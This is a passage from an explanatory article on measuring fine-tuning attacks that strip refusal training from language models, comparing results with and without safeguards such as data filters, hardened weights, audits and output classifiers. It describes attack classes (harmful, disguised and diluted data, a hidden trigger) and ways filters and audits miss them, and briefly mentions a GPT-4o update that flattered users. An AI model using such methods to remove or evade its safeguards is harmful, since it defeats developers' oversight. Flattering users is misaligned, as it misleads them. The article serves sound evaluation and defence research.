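# Comparing fine-tuning attacks on language models with and without safeguards

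## What a fine-tuning attack is, and why it is tested twice

Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. A fine-tuning attack is further training that makes a model answer requests it used to refuse. Unlike a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to trick a model into answering, a fine-tuning attack changes the model itself. Afterward, a plainly worded request is often enough to get a harmful answer.

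Researchers measure such an attack by putting a set of harmful requests to the retrained model. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides which answers are harmful. In the unguarded condition, nothing hinders the attacker's training and the judge scores the answers unfiltered. In the guarded condition, the same attack has to get past one or more safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop harmful answers. Researchers need both results because an attack that works very well on an unprotected model may fail at the first filter, while an attack built to get past filters may be weak even without them.

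### How a model learns to refuse

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, when they learn from trillions of words and word fragments. Some of that text is harmful, and pretraining doesn't teach a model to withhold it. Developers train the model to refuse later. The two usual methods are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's preferences among its answers. The part of this later training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training.

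Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge far more than it changes the knowledge itself. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. An attacker therefore seldom needs to teach the model anything dangerous, and only has to stop it from refusing.

Fine-tuning is the ordinary tool for changing a model's habits. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes it as additional training of a pretrained model on a specific task or dataset, to improve its performance or add skills. In the supervised form, the customer supplies requests x paired with desired answers y, and training adjusts the model's weights θ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make this quantity small:

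L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and E is the average over the training examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses this objective for benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. The formula has no term for safety, so it does not train the model to keep refusing if the examples contain no refusals, and it trains the model to give harmful answers if the examples contain them.

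A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a harmless answer. It can ramble, repeat the question or give useless advice. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore labels refusal and harm separately. The distinction between refusing and complying is even less clear in newer models, since *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes replacing flat refusals with answers that give whatever help is safe. The important outcome in the comparison is harmful compliance, which means giving real help with a harmful request.

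### Open weights and fine-tuning services

An attacker can change a model's weights in two ways. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on their own machines. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and may sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a copy of the model on it, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's interface. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download a model they have fine-tuned through its managed service.

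Anyone who holds a model's weights controls how the model is run. Developers often filter a model's inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Developers also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. When testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company returned to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Size still gives some protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

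A customer of a fine-tuning service controls much less, usually only the data. The provider chooses the training method and can inspect the dataset and the finished model. Even so, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argues that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

The services are also changing. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Some of the best-known experiments used OpenAI's service, so outside researchers will find them hard to repeat. Google and Microsoft both published guides to their own fine-tuning services in 2026, and Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.

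### The first measurements

One of those experiments shaped much of the later work in the field. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned one model of each kind: Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service. They gathered 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers reported the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that received a 5.

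Before the attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average harmfulness score of 1.13 and a harmfulness rate of 1.8%. Training it on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised the score to 4.75 and the rate to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training of the time made fairly superficial changes to a model.

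A model's answers depend partly on the standing instructions that precede the conversation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate varied between 0% and 5.5% as these changed. Qi and colleagues therefore used the same standing instructions before and after training for each dataset, so they could attribute the rise to the training.

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists several groups that reported findings similar to those of Qi and colleagues that autumn, one of them a day earlier. Qi and colleagues stand out because they also tested data that any filter would probably miss.

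### Three classes of attack

Once a provider screens training data, the useful way to sort attacks is by what the screening would find.

Openly harmful data consists of harmful requests with harmful answers. This is the simplest attack and the one that data filters exist to catch.

Harmless-looking data contains no single example that a reader would object to. Some attacks hide harmful content in a code. Others use content that really is harmless, but that the attacker has chosen or written so that training on it weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues tried ten examples of the second kind, and the harmfulness rate rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Their GPT-4 judge flagged none of these examples, though it had flagged all of the openly harmful ones. Huang and colleagues say that interest in such methods grew after OpenAI, Google and others began to filter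 uploads, and that attacks using only benign data are weaker than those using harmful data.

The third class of attack hides a small share of harmful examples in a large benign dataset. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, raising the proportion p of harmful examples made the model more harmful but barely affected its accuracy on the customer's own task, so the customer's results would not reveal the attack. Filtering is also difficult because filters flag some harmless data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that, on a dataset with 1% adversarial examples, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the adversarial ones.

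These distinctions matter only where somebody inspects the data. Nobody inspects it when the weights are open, so an attacker has no reason to dilute or disguise it. For this reason, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, used only harmful examples when running several attacks from the research on covert data.

At p = 0 the dataset is benign and the customer may have no bad intent, but training can still weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on school mathematics problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. However, in the experiments that Huang and colleagues present, training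 only on classifying film-review sentences hardly changed how harmful the model was. The cause of the effect is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

A rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that the attacker's data had a special effect. Ordinary data might also have caused part of the rise, so the natural control is a model fine-tuned on ordinary data.

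### Where safeguards act

Safeguards can intervene at several points between the training data and the answer that a user reads.

The earliest safeguard is the data filter. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one that automatically checks the uploaded data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The training job fails if the filter finds any above a set severity.

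Other safeguards are built into the model's weights. One is ordinary refusal training, which the attack is designed to remove. Developers can also harden the weights by training the model in ways meant to make its refusals survive later fine-tuning. They can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, which leaves an attacker less to recover. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can also mix examples of refusal into the customer's dataset.

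The provider can audit a fine-tuned model before anyone can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a test across 13 safety categories, each with its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and withholds it if it gives harmful answers too often. Like the researchers' own measurement, such an audit can miss harmful behavior because it covers only the requests somebody thought to include. For example, Qi and colleagues built a model with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% when a secret trigger was added to them.

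Two safeguards remain once the model is in use. The first is a rule about how answers begin. A language model writes word by word, each word depending on those before it, so the opening strongly affects whether the rest is a refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) mentions a group of defences that act on the first words alone. The second safeguard is an output classifier, a separate model that reads each answer and blocks those it finds harmful. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* page calls such filters a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. An attacked model therefore remains as harmful as before, even when the classifier blocks its answers.

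Of all these safeguards, only those in the weights come with a downloaded model, and the person who downloads it can leave out the rest. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, even if its weights have been hardened, so the realistic aim is to make the attack burdensome.

### The four cells of the comparison

A complete comparison crosses two questions: whether anyone has attacked the model, and whether a safeguard is in place.

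| | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Not attacked** | How often the original model already gives harmful answers | What the safeguard does to an untouched model, including any damage to ordinary use |
| **Attacked** | What the attack achieves with nothing in its way | How much of the attack's effect remains |

Published work often concentrates on the bottom row, but each cell helps rule out a mistaken conclusion. If an attacked model behind a filter gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, the filter's contribution depends on the result without it. If that result is 90%, the filter has stopped most of the harmful answers. If it is only 12%, the attack was weak and the filter made little difference. And if the original model already stood at 9%, the attack had little effect. The upper right cell is needed to detect a filter that blocks everything, since such a filter would score perfectly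 against every attack. Huang and colleagues accordingly require a defence to keep harmfulness low after fine-tuning and to let the model perform the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence.

How researchers test an attack with a safeguard in place depends on the safeguard. They can add an output classifier after fine-tuning and score the same answers with and without it. Weights must be hardened before the attack, so researchers have to run the attack separately on a hardened model and an unhardened one. A data filter may block the training entirely, leaving no attacked model to test, and the attack then counts as a failure.

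"Unguarded" means only that the attacker faces no safeguard beyond the model's refusal training, which the original model in the left-hand column still has.

### Two meanings of "uninhibited model"

Writers sometimes call a model "uninhibited", which can mean either of two things. The first is the attacked model in the unguarded condition, after an attack has removed some or all of its refusals. The second is a model with no trained tendency to refuse, such as one trained to be helpful without refusal training. Here, "unrestricted model" refers to the second kind, which serves as a reference for what full compliance looks like from a model of a given ability.

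The two can score quite differently. An attacked model may still refuse some requests, as Llama-2 did after the ten-example attack. The attack may also damage the model. Hossain and colleagues found that attacks chosen for harmfulness alone could yield models that scored as harmful but might be too degraded to give practical help. Comparing the attacked model with an unrestricted one reveals either problem. Without that comparison, a researcher who sees an attacked model give poor answers cannot tell whether the attack was incomplete or the model lacked the knowledge to do better even before the attack.

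A model fresh from pretraining has no refusal training, but it can be a poor reference because it has not learned to follow instructions either and may answer badly for that reason alone. Huang and colleagues use such a model more fairly by comparing two versions of Llama-2, one with safety training and one without, after fine-tuning both on the same mixtures of harmful and benign data. The version with safety training was slightly more resistant, but that advantage seemed to disappear once the harmful share was high enough.

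## Deciding what to compare and under what limits

A fine-tuning attack's score depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. A researcher therefore starts with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, access and resources. To compare results with and without safeguards, the researcher also decides which safeguards to use and what to keep the same in both conditions. All of these choices are best made before the first training run, because a researcher who makes them afterward can, even unintentionally, pick limits that make the attack or the safeguard look good.

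### Average case and worst case

Some people weaken a model's refusals by accident, while others try every method they can find to do it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats the first as a problem of average-case safety and the second as one of worst-case security, a distinction taken from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Average-case safety concerns how much damage typical fine-tuning does, so a mean over typical training jobs is a sensible summary. A safeguard fails on worst-case security if even one method succeeds, because the attacker will use that one.

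No test covers every possible attacker, so a worst-case claim needs limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues point to the way testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) also limits the test attack to the door and front face. UL Solutions' *anti theft device testing and certification* page describes separate levels for home gun safes. At the first level, one technician attacks for five minutes with common hand tools. At the second, two technicians attack for ten minutes with more aggressive tools, such as carbide drills. Someone who buys a TL-15 safe knows what the test covered, but not whether the safe would withstand an attack through the back wall.

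A claim about hardened weights can take the same form, for example that the model still refuses after a given number of fine-tuning steps with a given list of tools. The list has to be exact. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is a hardening method whose developers tested it against 28 "adversaries" and reported the mean result in their main table. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used a kind that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights, and that kind got past the defence. If two attacks out of 28 succeed completely and the others fail completely, the mean success rate is 7%, but the worst case is 100% because an attacker can choose one of the two that work.

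The mean is still useful alongside the worst case. For every model they test, Hossain and colleagues report both the highest score over all attacks and the average over the malicious ones. They read the average as a sign of how much an attacker might need to search.

A developer can also test a worst-case attack on its own model before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 and added at most marginally to the biological capabilities of existing open models. They were measuring the model against what an attacker could already get elsewhere, rather than whether a safeguard held. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial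 fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, but in August 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### What the attacker can reach and spend

The attacker's access determines which safeguards are worth testing.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Safeguards to test | Main summary |
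|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with no bad intent | Ordinary training data | Refusal training, added refusal examples, audit of the finished model | Average case |
| Malicious customer of a fine-tuning service | Training data chosen to pass inspection | Data filter, audit, output classifier | Worst case within the service's rules |
| Anyone who has downloaded the weights | Data, training method and how the model runs | Hardened weights, filtered pretraining data | Worst case |

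A good result in one row does not imply a good result in another. Someone who has the weights can also change the model by means other than fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues list several, including pruning (deleting some of the model's weights) and merging it with another model. An experiment that uses only fine-tuning therefore supports claims only about fine-tuning.

Budgets are harder to state, because researchers count them in tokens, training steps, computing power or effort, with no common standard. The choice of unit can change the impression a result gives. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data made models resist up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, but adds that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run a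 few thousand more. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps take perhaps minutes of work and tens of dollars. Steps are therefore a reasonable unit for comparing two defences, but a poor one for judging how much trouble either would cause an attacker.

Studies are also hard to compare when they measure attacks in different units. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers find that the best defences last for only several hundred steps. But one step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples a step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps, so some of that gap may be due to the difference in units.

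*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers an exact definition of resistance to fine-tuning. An attack protocol A specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights), the rule for the size of each change, and any random sampling. Resistance is the number of steps the attack needs:

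τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E_A[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the released weights and θ_t for the weights after t steps. L is the model's error on the attacker's dataset, E_A is the average over the randomness of the attack, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as successful. If the error never falls to ε, τ is infinite. Because τ depends on A, a model may resist one protocol for a long time and another hardly at all. The step count also leaves out any preparation before training, which a researcher has to report separately. For a comparison based on the model's answers, the judge's score would have to replace L, since a low error on the training data does not guarantee harmful compliance.

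The search for settings that work is an easily overlooked part of the budget. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials for every pairing of attack and model. They keep the trial that produces the most harmful answers, among those where the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10%. Without an equal search, a study could end up comparing a carefully tuned attack with one run once on default settings.

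### What a success rate estimates

Even with the attacker specified, two attack success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these rates because they estimate the survival rate among all such patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

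An attack success rate is also an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds on requests of a certain kind under certain conditions. For a single try, this is:

α = P[s(x, y) = 1], with the request x drawn from D and the answer y produced under C

The three letters make up what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model.

- The success criterion s defines which answers count as a success. The judge is only a practical substitute for it, and often an imperfect one.
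- The distribution D describes the harmful requests that the claim is about. The test set is meant to be a sample from it.
- The conditions C cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

A researcher who makes several tries at a request also needs a rule for combining them into one verdict.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. For example, it isn't meaningful to compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Success rates for two categories of harm may not be comparable either, because nobody has checked that the requests in each are equally difficult. The second requirement, measurement validity, is that the scores accurately reflect their estimands. A judge that makes more mistakes on one attack's answers than on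 another's would violate it. A larger test set fixes neither problem, because it reduces only random error.

A precise definition isn't necessarily useful. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus", which a researcher could measure perfectly without learning anything about safety.

### One answer against 392

Their main example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that their method was more effective.

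The researchers drew far more answers per request with Generation Exploitation than with GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The researchers drew eight answers from each of 49 configurations, or 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG runs a 500-step search for text to add to the request, and the researchers then drew one answer.

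If a request has a probability p of success on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability that at least one of K = 392 answers succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. Even at p = 0.001, it is 0.32.

0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often one particular answer does. These two numbers therefore can't show whether GCG is better or worse than the other method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if it succeeded with any of 392 of the 500 strings it passes through during its search.

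They also repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers per request under each configuration. The success rate for one answer stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, where it rose. The rate for the best of 49 climbed steadily as the model's choice of words became more random. Suppose that 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 0.20 for both one try and 49. If instead every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the rate is still 0.20 for one try but practically 1 for 49. Randomness gives more requests a small chance of success, and repeated tries make a success on each of them more likely.

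An attack that does better than another at one try may do worse at many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini trailed another at one try but led it at 15. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one attack led another by 64% to 32%, but trailed it by 16% to 66% after they changed the number and arrangement of tries. Because they changed both at once, the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

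Running thousands of tries is expensive, but Feng and colleagues give a way to estimate the result from fewer. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate at a large number of tries N then follows from the rate at a smaller number n:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

The exponent a, which the researcher fits to the observed successes, determines how fast the failure rate falls with more tries. If the success rate is 0.60 at 100 tries and a = 0.4, the formula gives about 0.84 at 1,000. In tests of the formula, predictions for 1,000 tries based on data from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is plausible for repeated answers from one model but not for an attacker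 who learns from each failure.

### Asking again as a baseline

If many tries can make any attack look good, the natural baseline is to repeat the unmodified request just as often. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024), who had compared 17 jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues allowed the jailbreaks about 50 tries at each request but tried the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.31 with one try, and 0.83 when Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

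The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were also not clearly harmful, which would raise any baseline. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same model on 50 other requests. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. A lenient judge evidently inflates the effect of asking again, but the effect is still large under a strict one. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but the unequal comparison would be a mistake with any model.

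The same mistake can distort a comparison of unguarded and guarded results. Suppose an attacked model gives a harmful answer half the time, and an output classifier lets through one harmful answer in 50. The chance of success per try is then 0.50 without the classifier and 0.01 with it.

| Tries per request | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 50 | Practically 1 | 0.39 |

Either row is a fair comparison. A researcher who sampled one answer in the unguarded condition but made up to 50 tries against the classifier would report 0.50 and 0.39, and the classifier would seem almost useless. Both conditions need the same number of tries, and a blocked answer has to count as a try. If the provider would suspend an account after ten blocked answers, for example, that limit belongs in the threat model, and the researcher can report both conditions at ten tries.

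### What fine-tuning adds

Chouldechova and colleagues built their framework for prompt-based attacks. They exclude attacks that rely on fine-tuning or access to the weights, which they say need a different setup. Their two requirements still make sense for such attacks, but the conditions C have to include at least three more things.

The first addition is the training budget, including the search for settings. Each setting an attacker tries produces another model, and there are several ways to summarize the results from all these models. The summaries can differ widely. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 versions of a jailbreak that hides requests in a code against Mistral-7B. An attacker who knew the best version would have succeeded on 81% of requests, one who picked a version blindly would have succeeded on 16% on average,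 and one who tried all 36 on every request would have succeeded on all of them. Someone who has trained 40 models could likewise use the best one or put each request to all 40.

Choosing the best model by its score on the test requests and then reporting that same score also introduces a bias, because some of that score is luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of requests and scoring it on another.

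Training randomness is the second addition. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, for instance because the examples were in a different order. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated attacks five times with different random seeds, and for two published defences, changing the seed was sometimes enough for an attack to succeed where it had been reported to fail. Repeated answers from one model can't reveal this variation, since they all come from the same training run. For example, an attack might have a one-in-five chance of taking hold in each run, after which the model always complies, and otherwise have no effect. Fifty answers from a single run would include a success with probability 0.20, while ten answers from each of five runs would include one with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. A researcher therefore has to state the number of runs as well as the number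 of answers, and whether the score is the mean over runs or the best of them.

The third addition is a rule for rejected training jobs, which have no counterpart in prompt attacks. Suppose a researcher submits ten datasets to a fine-tuning service. The filter rejects eight, and the two resulting models give harmful answers to 90% of requests. The success rate is 0.90 among accepted jobs, but 0.18 if rejected jobs count as failures. The right figure for the filter's overall effect is 0.18, while 0.90 describes the models an attacker gets from accepted jobs. Leaving out rejected jobs without saying so would hide the cases in which the filter worked.

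The attacker's budget includes the number of submissions as well as the number of answers, because an attacker can resubmit after a rejection. If each job independently has a 20% chance of acceptance, an attacker who can submit ten jobs has an 89% chance of getting at least one model. A provider that closes accounts after the first rejection faces a much weaker attacker.

The two conditions can have equal budgets but different fine-tuning recipes. The settings that work best on an unprotected model may work poorly on a hardened one, and a worst-case attacker would change them. For this reason, Qi, Wei and colleagues ask that claims of robustness rest on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. A fair comparison allows the same amount of searching in each condition and lets the attacker choose settings separately for each. Reusing the recipe from the unprotected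 model is also legitimate, but it tests the safeguard against an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

### What to fix and publish in advance

Many of these problems are impossible to correct afterward unless the researcher has kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the existing logs were not enough to reanalyse. It helps to store every answer with its verdict, under restricted access where the content is dangerous, and to report the score of every setting tried. Before the first run, a researcher should write down and publish:

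- the attacker's aim and access, and whether the claim concerns the average or the worst case;
- the safeguards in the guarded condition, and whether the attacker knows about them and can adapt;
- the training budget in examples, steps and money, the number of settings to try, and the greatest acceptable loss of general ability;
- the number of training runs for each setting, and whether the score will be their mean or their maximum;
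- the number of training jobs the attacker may submit, and how rejected jobs count;
- the success criterion, the judge, and the kinds of request that the test set represents;
- the number of answers per request, equal in all conditions, with the result for a single answer reported as well;
- the baselines, including the original model given plain requests with the same number of tries, and a model fine-tuned on ordinary data.

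## Choosing harmful requests and scoring the answers

An attack success rate depends on which requests a researcher gives the model and how the judge scores the answers. Changing either can change the rate a great deal, even for the same model. Researchers usually take both the requests and the scoring method from one published benchmark, but they can also take them from different benchmarks, so a paper has to name the source of each.

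### Faults in a set of requests

A request is useful for testing if the original model refuses it, a capable model could answer it, and the answer would help someone cause harm. Many published requests don't meet all three conditions. To build the StrongREJECT benchmark, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, searched seven older collections with a total of 1,311 requests and kept only 92. They left out many that were repetitive, impossible to answer or not clearly harmful, and some whose answers would have been dangerous to publish.

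AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests written by a language model, is repetitive. Of its 520 requests, 24 ask how to make a bomb, so a model that reliably refuses this one subject gets credit for it 24 times. The set also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because near-identical requests tend to succeed or fail together.

Other requests have no possible answer. One set includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists none. Another asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model is unlikely to have learned. A failure on such a request is not evidence about refusals, and a lenient judge may count an invented answer as a success.

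Some requests would harm nobody if a model answered them. Souly and colleagues cite a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. They also dropped whole categories, such as lobbying, because models almost always answered the requests in them.

A simple calculation shows how these faults distort a comparison. Suppose that a share h of the requests is harmless and always gets an answer, and that a share u is unanswerable and always counts as a failure. If r is the success rate on the sound requests, the measured rate is:

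measured rate = h + (1 − h − u) × r

If h and u are both 10%, a model that refuses every sound request scores 10%, and one that answers them all scores 90%. An attack that removed every refusal would therefore seem to raise the rate by 80 points instead of 100, and the original model would look less safe than it is.

Providers also change their rules, so a request that models refused in 2024 may get an ordinary answer now. The easiest check is to give the original model every request before the attack and read any answers it gives. A researcher who then removes requests has to remove them from every condition.

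### The main request sets

The best-known sets serve different purposes, and some come with a scoring method of their own.

| Set | Contents | Main use | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests written by a language model | Comparison with older jailbreak research | Many near-duplicates |
| HEx-PHI | 330 requests in 11 categories from company usage policies | Fine-tuning attacks | Later papers use smaller versions |
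| HarmBench | Harmful requests and a trained classifier | Automated testing of jailbreaks | Built for attacks through prompts |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviours and a standard scoring method | Comparison of jailbreaks | Small |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests in six categories and a scoring rubric | Measuring how much help an answer gives | Requests need no expert knowledge |
| BeaverTails | Questions and answers with human preferences | Training both safeguards and attacks | Training and test data may overlap |

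Two more specialized sets are SORRY-Bench, which spreads its requests evenly over many narrow topics to show which topics a model refuses, and ClearHarm, which includes only requests with no harmless interpretation.

HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests from the 2023 experiments of Qi and colleagues. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) used a version with 300 requests in 10 categories. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used only five categories, which left 150 requests. Two HEx-PHI scores may therefore come from quite different tests.

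Souly and colleagues deliberately chose easy requests for StrongREJECT, ones that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes it possible to check the answers and fairly safe to publish them. But a high score shows only that a model will give ordinary harmful help, not that it could help an expert or offer anything an attacker couldn't find with a search engine. SafetyGap, a benchmark on biological, chemical and cyber attacks, comes closer to measuring those abilities.

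Another problem is that the training data for a fine-tuning attack may come from the same source as the test, so an attacked model might do well by repeating answers it has seen. This is an obvious risk with BeaverTails because researchers often train on it. The risk is less obvious with StrongREJECT, but 25 of its 313 requests come from AdvBench, so a model trained on AdvBench has already seen about 8% of the test. Orgad and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using AdvBench to decide how to modify their models and HEx-PHI to test them.

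### How closely the benchmarks agree

The choice of benchmark matters because benchmarks differ in how they rank the effects of attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran eight attacks on six models and recorded how much each of the 48 combinations changed the score on several benchmarks. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the combinations rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation with StrongREJECT was 0.71 for JailbreakBench, 0.66 for SafetyGap and 0.54 for Policy-Eval, which rates answers against Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies.

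If the changes in score follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.71 agree about 76% of the time on which of two randomly chosen combinations produced the larger rise. The rate is about 74% for a correlation of 0.66 and 69% for 0.54, compared with 50% by chance. The benchmarks differ in both their requests and their scoring methods, so the correlations do not show which of the two causes the disagreement.

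Any of these benchmarks will detect an attack that takes a model from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering nearly all of them. But when two attacks are similarly effective, the choice of benchmark can easily determine which one appears stronger, so a researcher who wants to rank them needs at least two benchmarks.

### Refusal phrases

The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it detects only whether a refusal is missing, not whether the answer helps with the harmful request.

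Researchers still score answers by searching for refusal phrases. Cheung and Yang, who studied how training a model to be warm affects its safety, gave each model 265 adversarial requests and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. By that rule, 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful before any fine-tuning. Some of them may have continued the request instead of answering it. Hossain and colleagues read small samples by hand and found that Llama-3 models without instruction training often did this. The smallest one did so nine times out of ten and never refused, so a phrase search would have counted all of its answers as harmful.

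A phrase search can also miss a refusal. One reply that Cheung and Yang present as a safe outcome begins "I'm really sorry, but I'm not quite sure what you mean". *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) lists the eight phrases used in its search, including "I'm sorry". The word "really" prevents a match with that phrase, and the reply contains none of the other seven. The list also includes "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer with full instructions and a warning that the act is illegal would count as a refusal.

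### Moderation scores

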